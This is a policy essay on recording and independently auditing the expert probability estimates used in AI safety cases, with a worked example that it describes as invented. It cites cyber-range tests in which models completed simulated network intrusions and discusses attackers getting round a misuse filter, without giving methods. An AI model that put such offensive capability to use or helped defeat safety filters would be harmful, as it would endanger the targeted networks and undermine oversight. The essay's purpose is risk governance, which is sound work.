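In April 2026, a model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder simulations, called cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run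 stopped because of an unrelated fault.

Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The people who built the test therefore misjudged how soon a model would beat it. The models ran with their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, so we can't infer from the result what a criminal could do with the public product.

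Suppose a safety case had cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and put the chance that OpenAI's best model could break into such a network at 5%. That estimate might have been reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol but would have been badly wrong for the next model. OpenAI itself had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at its "High" threshold for cyber capabilities, below "Critical", but said it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. The "Critical" threshold includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

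Scores on small tasks would have given less warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that average success on single network-attack exercises rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and barely changed on evading detection. Small gains matter more in a long attack, where every step has to work. If an attack has 20 independent steps, an attacker who succeeds at each step 85% of the time completes the attack about 4% of the time. An attacker who succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. A developer should therefore review its estimates when a model first completes a long task, as well as when average scores jump.

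The record should name the test behind each estimate. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Irregular's tests differed from AISI's, so the two results need not conflict, but a safety case that cited only one could give a very different impression depending on which it cited.

Every estimate needs both an expiry date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. The list covers changes that someone notices, such as a new model or a published attack. The expiry date is needed for gradual changes, such as attackers getting better at using the model. The NRC asks experts at the first workshop how long their judgment will last, and returns to the question at the third. Asking early is sensible because the experts have not yet given any estimates to defend.

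Each estimate's expiry date should be no later than the developer's next expected major model. A one-year limit would be too long, since models beat both AISI's easier range and its hardest one within eight months. An expired estimate may still be right, and the experts may need only an hour to confirm it. Until they do, the developer should treat the claim that depends on it as unsupported.

### What existing checklists require

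Health researchers have written checklists for reporting expert judgment. *Reporting guidelines for the use of expert judgement in model-based economic evaluations* (Iglesias, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) presents one developed through a Delphi survey. The researchers invited 50 specialists, 12 of whom completed both rounds, and generally kept a criterion if at least 75% of the panel thought it necessary.

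Under the 16 criteria for studies that elicit numbers, researchers should explain why they needed experts, how they chose them, and how they piloted the exercise. They should make the questions and training materials available and describe how they combined the answers. They should also report every individual estimate with its distribution, and explain how the economic model will use the result.

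A second list has 11 criteria for Delphi studies that collect opinions. Researchers should publish the questionnaire from each round, report the response rates and define consensus. They should also say whether they asked people with outlying answers for their reasons.

Iglesias and colleagues dropped a criterion on how researchers record the data because only 8 of the 12 specialists supported it, one vote short of the 75% threshold. They kept an ethics criterion with the same support on the Delphi list because most journals require it anyway. A regulator should restore the data criterion, because an answer that an expert typed into a dated form is much better evidence than a facilitator's memory of a meeting.

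Two newer checklists are for studies that seek agreement. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) covers any consensus method in biomedicine. Its items include how the organisers chose the panel, what they counted as consensus and what conflicts of interest the members had. DELPHISTAR, from *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024), covers only Delphi studies. Its items include the choice of experts, the number of rounds and the feedback between them. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends using one of these checklists and naming the experts if they consent. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, it is uncertain how many researchers will do so.

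A safety case needs a probability, but the experts don't have to agree on it. ACCORD and DELPHISTAR are therefore most useful when a developer claims "expert consensus", as Google DeepMind did in its argument about scheming. For probability estimates, the 16 criteria are a better starting point, but they have no separate entries for experts' financial interests, an expiry date or later changes to an estimate.

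### A record for AI safety cases

The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate risk. Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these methods and that specialists haven't agreed on them. A regulator can require a good record before specialists agree, because any method that uses experts produces questions, answers and reasons that can be recorded.

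The proposed provenance record below combines nuclear and health guidance with some additions for AI, marked "new":

| Field | What the developer writes down | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | The wording, definitions, period, type of attacker, and versions of the model and safeguards | NRC; versions are new |
| Need for judgment | Why nobody could measure the quantity, and what data the developer looked for | Iglesias and colleagues |
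| Experts and interests | Names, employers, financial interests, any part in building the system, who chose them and who declined | NRC; the last two are new |
| Evidence shown | All the data, including data nobody used, and which expert saw which confidential item | NRC; the confidential list is new |
| Answers | Each expert's estimate and range before and after discussion | The IDEA protocol; Iglesias and colleagues for individual results |
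| Reasons | Why each expert gave the estimate, and why any expert changed it | NRC |
| Aggregation rule | How the organisers combined the answers, and the date they chose the rule | NRC and Iglesias and colleagues; the date is new |
| Dissent | Views that differ widely, the reply to each, and the result each would give | NRC |
| Later changes | The old and new figures, who asked for the change, when and why | New |
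| Use in the argument | The claim that depends on the number, and the value at which that claim fails | NRC for the use; NICE for the value |
| Expiry | A date, and the events that trigger an earlier review | NRC; AI triggers are new |
| Machine estimates | The model version, settings, exact prompts and every run, including discarded ones | New |

The record has a field for later changes because someone may round an estimate after the panel gives it, or replace it after seeing that the safety case fails. Some changes will be improvements, but the safety case should not attribute to the experts a number they never gave. The NRC has project teams send the compiled results back to the experts to check for errors. AI developers should likewise have the experts check the figure that appears in the final safety case.

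Organisers should also keep each answer in its original form. If they convert it to another format, an auditor will need both versions to check the conversion. In the NRC's study of fire-damaged cables, some experts did not want to express their uncertainty in the format the organisers had chosen. The peer reviewers advised future teams to be flexible about this and to make sure any conversion didn't distort what the experts believed.

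The developer has to fill in the record as the work proceeds, because nobody can reliably reconstruct an expert's first answer after a two-hour argument about it.

### The record filled in

The attack example from the sensitivity tests shows how the record works. With the other inputs at their best estimates, the number of extra successful attacks a year is 4 × (1 − efficacy). The limit is 1, so the safeguard must stop at least 75% of attempts. All the details below are invented.

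| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | From 1 March to 31 May 2027, what share of attempts by organised criminals to get help with this attack from model 4.1, behind filter 12, will fail? All retries by one attacker count as a single attempt. |
| Need for judgment | The filter is not yet in public use, and a red team cannot copy everything criminals might do. |
| Experts and interests | Two employees and four outsiders. An independent facilitator chose the outsiders, and three other people declined. |
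| Evidence shown | A 300-hour red-team exercise and records of banned accounts. A, B, C and D read the full transcripts; E and F read a summary. |
| Aggregation rule | Equal weights, chosen on 2 February, before anyone gave an estimate. The final average is 85%. |
| Dissent | F expects someone to publish a way round the filter within weeks, as happened with filter 11. Nobody on the panel gave a reason to expect otherwise. |
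| Later changes | On 9 February, the product manager asked to exclude F, who had not read the transcripts. The facilitator refused and arranged access. F read them and stayed at 60%. |
| Use in the argument | At 85%, the model causes 0.6 extra attacks a year. The claim fails below 75%. |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the model or filter changes, someone publishes a way round the filter, or a red team gets through in under 20 hours. |
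| Machine estimates | One model from another company, with one prompt and 20 runs: 78% to 93%, median 87%. The prompt, settings and all the runs are on file. The average does not include them. |

The answers and main reasons are easier to read in a separate table:

| Expert | Before | After | 90% range after | Main reason | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, employee who built the filter | 96% | 95% | 90–98% | The filter blocks every method the red team used in its first week | 0.20 |
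| B, employee on another team | 95% | 94% | 88–98% | Filter 12 fixes the known faults in filter 11 | 0.24 |
| C, paid red-teamer | 90% | 88% | 72–95% | Getting through took skill that few criminals have | 0.48 |
| D, paid red-teamer | 88% | 85% | 65–94% | Splitting a request into harmless parts sometimes worked | 0.60 |
| E, police cybercrime specialist | 90% | 88% | 70–96% | Most groups give up and use other tools | 0.48 |
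| F, university researcher | 70% | 60% | 30–85% | One published method would help every attacker at once | 1.60 |

If the facilitator had excluded F, the average would have been 90% and the result would have been 0.4 extra attacks. A safety case that gave only "90%, based on expert judgment" could therefore have come from this panel with one person removed.

The ranges are just as informative, because every outsider's range includes the 75% at which the claim fails and neither employee's does. The employees may know the filter better, or their interests may have made them overconfident. The averages can't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters because the employees' average of 94.5% gives 0.22 extra attacks, while the outsiders' average of about 80% gives 0.79.

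A reviewer can use the experts' reasons to decide what to check next. F's forecast depends on how quickly people find and share a way round a new filter. The developer could look up how long its earlier filters lasted and how soon it fixed each fault. If the filters usually lasted six months, F should probably raise the estimate, but if they lasted two weeks, the other five experts would need to justify theirs. A regulator would know to ask for those dates only because the record includes F's reason.

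### Matching the effort to the number

A safety case may depend on dozens of estimates, and few deserve this much work. When setting the level of effort, the NRC tells project teams to consider a question's complexity, its importance for safety, and how strongly specialists disagree about it. The NRC's planning form has a column where the team justifies the level of effort for each part of the process. AI developers should have to give the same justification.

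Sensitivity analysis can sort the estimates by how much documentation they need. If no plausible value could change the conclusion, even together with other errors, the developer needs only a short entry with the question, the source, the date and the calculation showing this. If an estimate could change the conclusion only in combination with others, two or three people should answer separately and give their reasons. Estimates that could reverse the conclusion alone, such as the filter's efficacy, need the full record, with outside experts and participatory peer review.

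Because a narrow range could push an awkward estimate into the lowest category, the regulator should approve the ranges before anyone sorts the estimates.

The full process also has to fit between releases. SaferAI's ransomware panel took eight weeks, which could be most of the time a developer has before its next model. A standing panel would help, because its members could complete the training and the full set of questions once a year, then meet for half a day before each release to review the estimates that the new model or safeguards might have changed. The panel should also include an outside member to look for estimates that the developer wrongly assumed were unaffected.

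## Who should audit these judgments, and what must they be able to see?

Few developers would volunteer to keep such a record and let outsiders question the people named in it. Laws in Europe and California already make them disclose something about how they assess catastrophic risk, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Only the European rules explicitly call for an estimate of probability, and none of these rules requires an outsider to test one.

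### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms such models could cause. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each risk. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report contains the risk estimates, a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

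This is closer to the record proposed above than anything in American law, but it leaves large gaps. The Code allows estimates in words, so a developer can comply by calling a catastrophe "unlikely". It doesn't require the developer to name who made the estimate or report how many people disagreed. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, but they test the model, not the estimate. The AI Office can demand further information, so it can at least ask a developer what "unlikely" means.

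California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that explains what assessments and mitigations they have and why they believe these are adequate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). For models they use internally, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk", usually every three months (California Legislature).

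The word "summary" is weak because a developer could summarise the six-person panel in the filled-in record as "experts judged the safeguard effective", without mentioning the 60% estimate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the summaries about internal use are confidential, so outside researchers can't check them for such omissions. SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and without a record of the estimates behind a "low" rating, the state would struggle to show that the rating was unreasonable.

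*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is the Carnegie Endowment's November study of how California is implementing the law. It describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The study treats the level of detail in the frameworks as a choice California still has to make. It also concludes that the state needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so the checking is currently less developed than the arrangements that rely on trusting companies.

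New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's. It also creates a state office to oversee the developers. That office could ask about the judgments behind a framework, but RAISE, like SB 53, doesn't require an independent audit of those judgments.

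The federal commitments include hiring auditors. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord that the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes as voluntary. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have, by 31 January 2027, "minimum internal standards for internal controls" meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

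An auditor could monitor all of that without seeing a probability. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no set deadline. The contracts therefore matter more than the accord. A company that wanted a serious audit could give its auditor the right to see every estimate behind a release decision and to interview the people who made it.

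Congress is considering three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards.
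- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release and rely on independent verification organisations.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of FRONTIER could allow an audit to miss the judgments altogether. As the Foundation for American Innovation describes it, a licensed verifier assesses whether a developer's framework is adequate, and an auditor certifies that the developer follows it. Suppose the framework requires experts to assess every safeguard before release. The verifier could approve that requirement, and the auditor could certify compliance after finding that six experts had made the assessments, without either having to check whether 85% was a reasonable estimate.

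### An audit in six steps

In the filled-in record, the experts' average efficacy of 85% implies 0.6 extra successful attacks a year. The limit is 1, and the developer's claim fails if efficacy is below 75%. An auditor could check that judgment as follows (the findings, like the record, are invented):

1. Pick the probabilities that decide the conclusion. Sensitivity analysis has already identified efficacy. The auditor should also draw some estimates at random from those the developer classed as unimportant, because that is where a developer would hide an awkward one. If 5 of 60 such estimates belong in a higher class, a random sample of 10 has a 61% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance.

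2. Trace each probability to its source. The auditor compares the published figure with the expert's original dated answer, then interviews the expert without the developer present and asks what question they thought they were answering. Here, expert C reveals that 88% was the share of *requests* the filter would refuse. For attackers who keep trying, C would have said 70%.

3. Check the dates against the release decision. The auditor needs board minutes, launch plans and any contracts that promised customers the model by a certain day. An estimate made after the decision cannot have been a reason for it. The estimate may still be right, but the safety case then gives a false account of why the developer released the model.

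4. Rerun the risk model, from the experts' answers to the final figure, on the auditor's own computer. The auditor then repeats the sensitivity tests with ranges the developer didn't choose.

5. Put a sample of the questions to independent experts. They get the same wording and evidence but not the first panel's answers. The auditor can't afford to repeat every question, so should favour those where a small change would reverse the conclusion. Four new experts say 82%, 80%, 70% and 60%, an average of 73%.

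6. Report each disagreement as a change in the conclusion:

| Estimate used | Efficacy | Extra attacks a year | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's panel | 85% | 0.60 | Yes |
| The same panel with C's answer corrected | 82% | 0.72 | Yes |
| The independent experts | 73% | 1.08 | No |
| All ten experts, with C's answer corrected | 78% | 0.86 | Yes |

A regulator would not know what to do with a report that expressed "some concerns about the elicitation". The table shows that C's misunderstanding did not change the result, but that the choice of experts could. It doesn't show that the first panel was wrong, because with six people on one panel and four on the other, a gap of nine points could easily be due to who happened to be invited. But a developer that has to demonstrate safety can't rely on a conclusion that fails with another reasonable panel, so it should test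 the filter further or strengthen it.

The developer should also have to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 449 outside evaluations of AI models published between March 2023 and August 2026. It found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Some companies may have fixed problems privately or without giving credit, so the true share of neglected findings is probably lower, but outsiders can't tell which problems remain. Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for response, remediation and follow-up, as in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

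### How much an auditor needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. In the table, the last column applies the first two levels to the six steps above:

| Level | Time | Access | Steps it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, plus limited private information about it and related decisions | Checking some dates, and rerunning the risk model if the developer supplies it |
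| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least months | A partial view inside key systems, samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety cases, records of decisions, and interviews with staff | Also tracing estimates and questioning the staff behind them |

Even AAL-2 doesn't specifically include fresh estimates from independent experts, so a regulator would have to add that step. The two higher levels extend to continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets AAL-1 as the starting point and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

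An audit of judgments needs an unusual mix of these levels. To find out why an expert said 85%, an auditor needs access to the expert, the evidence and the decision records, but probably not to the model's internal workings. A regulator could therefore require AAL-2 access to people and documents straight away, while auditors and developers work out how to inspect the systems safely. This limited audit would be cheaper than a full AAL-2 audit and less likely to expose trade secrets. But it could not catch a developer that gave its experts false test results, which is a reason to also inspect some original test logs.

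### Who does it, and who pays?

Government staff can have legal powers and don't depend on the developer for their next contract. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in using those powers. But a government may not match the salaries that AI companies offer the same specialists. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to share its assumptions, so regulators should rotate them.

Accredited firms can expand faster, but a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence of the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. It proposes that auditors disclose conflicts of interest, limit their financial dependence on any client and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditor and client. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees auditors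 of public companies.

The July FRONTIER bill would similarly let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unsound. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed this power.

A public institute such as Britain's AISI can develop expertise across many companies' models and may be able to work with classified evidence. But politicians control its budget and sometimes what it publishes. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* notes that the Trump administration reportedly told AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

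Who chooses and pays the auditor probably matters more than what kind of organisation the auditor is. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their emissions.

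The rechecks would be weaker in AI, because a second auditor cannot measure a subjective probability the way a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. A regulator could still charge developers a levy, assign auditors from an accredited pool, and have a second auditor repeat a few audits without seeing the first report. NICE already does something similar, in that the company does not choose the university team that examines its model. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

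### Evidence that the public cannot see

An auditor who can't read the red team's successful attacks can't judge an estimate that relies on them. The auditor should see everything the developer's experts saw, if necessary in a secure room on the developer's premises. Signatories of the EU's Code must already give the AI Office an unredacted report unless national security law prevents it. California allows redactions in published documents, but developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

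The public version of an audit should list each secret item, say which estimate it affected and give the result without it. For example, if the independent experts would put efficacy at 70% without the red team's transcripts, the result would be 1.2 extra attacks. Readers would see how much the result depends on trusting the auditor about the transcripts, without learning how to defeat the filter.

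Regulators also need limits on their secrecy. The US government reviews models under an unpublished framework, and Tech Policy Press argues that developers should be able to appeal a decision and should receive a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning behind it, with only narrow security redactions. Without that explanation, a developer could document every probability in its safety case and still have no way to find out which one the regulator had rejected.

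### Objections to auditing

Qualified auditors are scarce, and the EU's Code excuses a developer that searches early and openly for an independent evaluator and cannot find one. But auditing judgments mainly requires people who know how to question experts and check models, and nuclear safety and health economics have been training such people for decades. If six companies each release four major models a year, and each audit takes four people six weeks, the audits would require 576 person-weeks a year, or about 13 full-time staff.

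Independent specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons are much harder to find, because AI companies hire so many of them. By the time Singer and colleagues published their study, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Neither could now audit their new employer, though their moves don't cast doubt on the study. A regulator should build a list of outside experts before it needs them, and pay them well enough to stay independent.

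Developers will also object to delay. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and by the time it ends the developer may have released another model. But much of the work can start earlier. The auditor can sit in on the elicitation, as participatory peer reviewers do, and the independent panel can answer its questions while the developer finishes its tests. After the first audit, the auditor needs to re-examine only the estimates that a new model or safeguard might have changed, plus a random sample of the others. If even that takes too long, the developer can begin with a small release to vetted customers. The regulator should still require the audit to end before full release, because findings after that come too late to prevent harm from the model.

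The danger that honest records will be used in court is harder to deal with. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If one expert had put the chance of such an action at 20% when the others said 2%, a lawyer for the victims would use that estimate against the developer. Experts who know this may write only what they would be happy to hear read out in court, and developers may stop inviting pessimistic experts.

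US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air accidents as evidence in civil suits for damages, which keeps the reports separate from disputes over blame. An AI law could likewise prevent claimants from using a single dissenting estimate as proof of negligence. It should not protect developers that alter or destroy records, and claimants should still be able to use the underlying test results. Total immunity would go too far, because the fear of being sued gives developers a reason to take pessimistic estimates seriously.

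A good record can also help the developer in court. Under SB 53, a developer accused of making a misleading statement can reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defense is much stronger if the developer can produce six dated estimates, its answer to the dissenter and the calculation that followed.

The most serious objection is that people will fill in the forms and stop thinking. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

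Haddon-Cave found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed over its work. For the hazard covering the compartment where the fire probably started, it rated a fuel leak as "Improbable", although leaks were a familiar problem in the fleet. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without having properly read the reports. Despite the documented probability and the outside reviewer, nobody compared the "Improbable" rating with the maintenance records, which tracing the judgment to its source would have required.

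Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short and "document-lite", which is another reason to reserve the full 12-field record for the few estimates that can reverse the conclusion. Auditors can look for signs of form-filling, such as several experts giving their reasons in identical words, or panels whose members never change an estimate after discussion. Above all, they should question experts in person, because someone who has copied an estimate from the last safety case will find it hard to explain what would make it wrong. If a developer's records cover ten releases and no estimate has delayed a release or led to a stronger safeguard, the auditor should ask the people who approved those releases what they used the estimates for.
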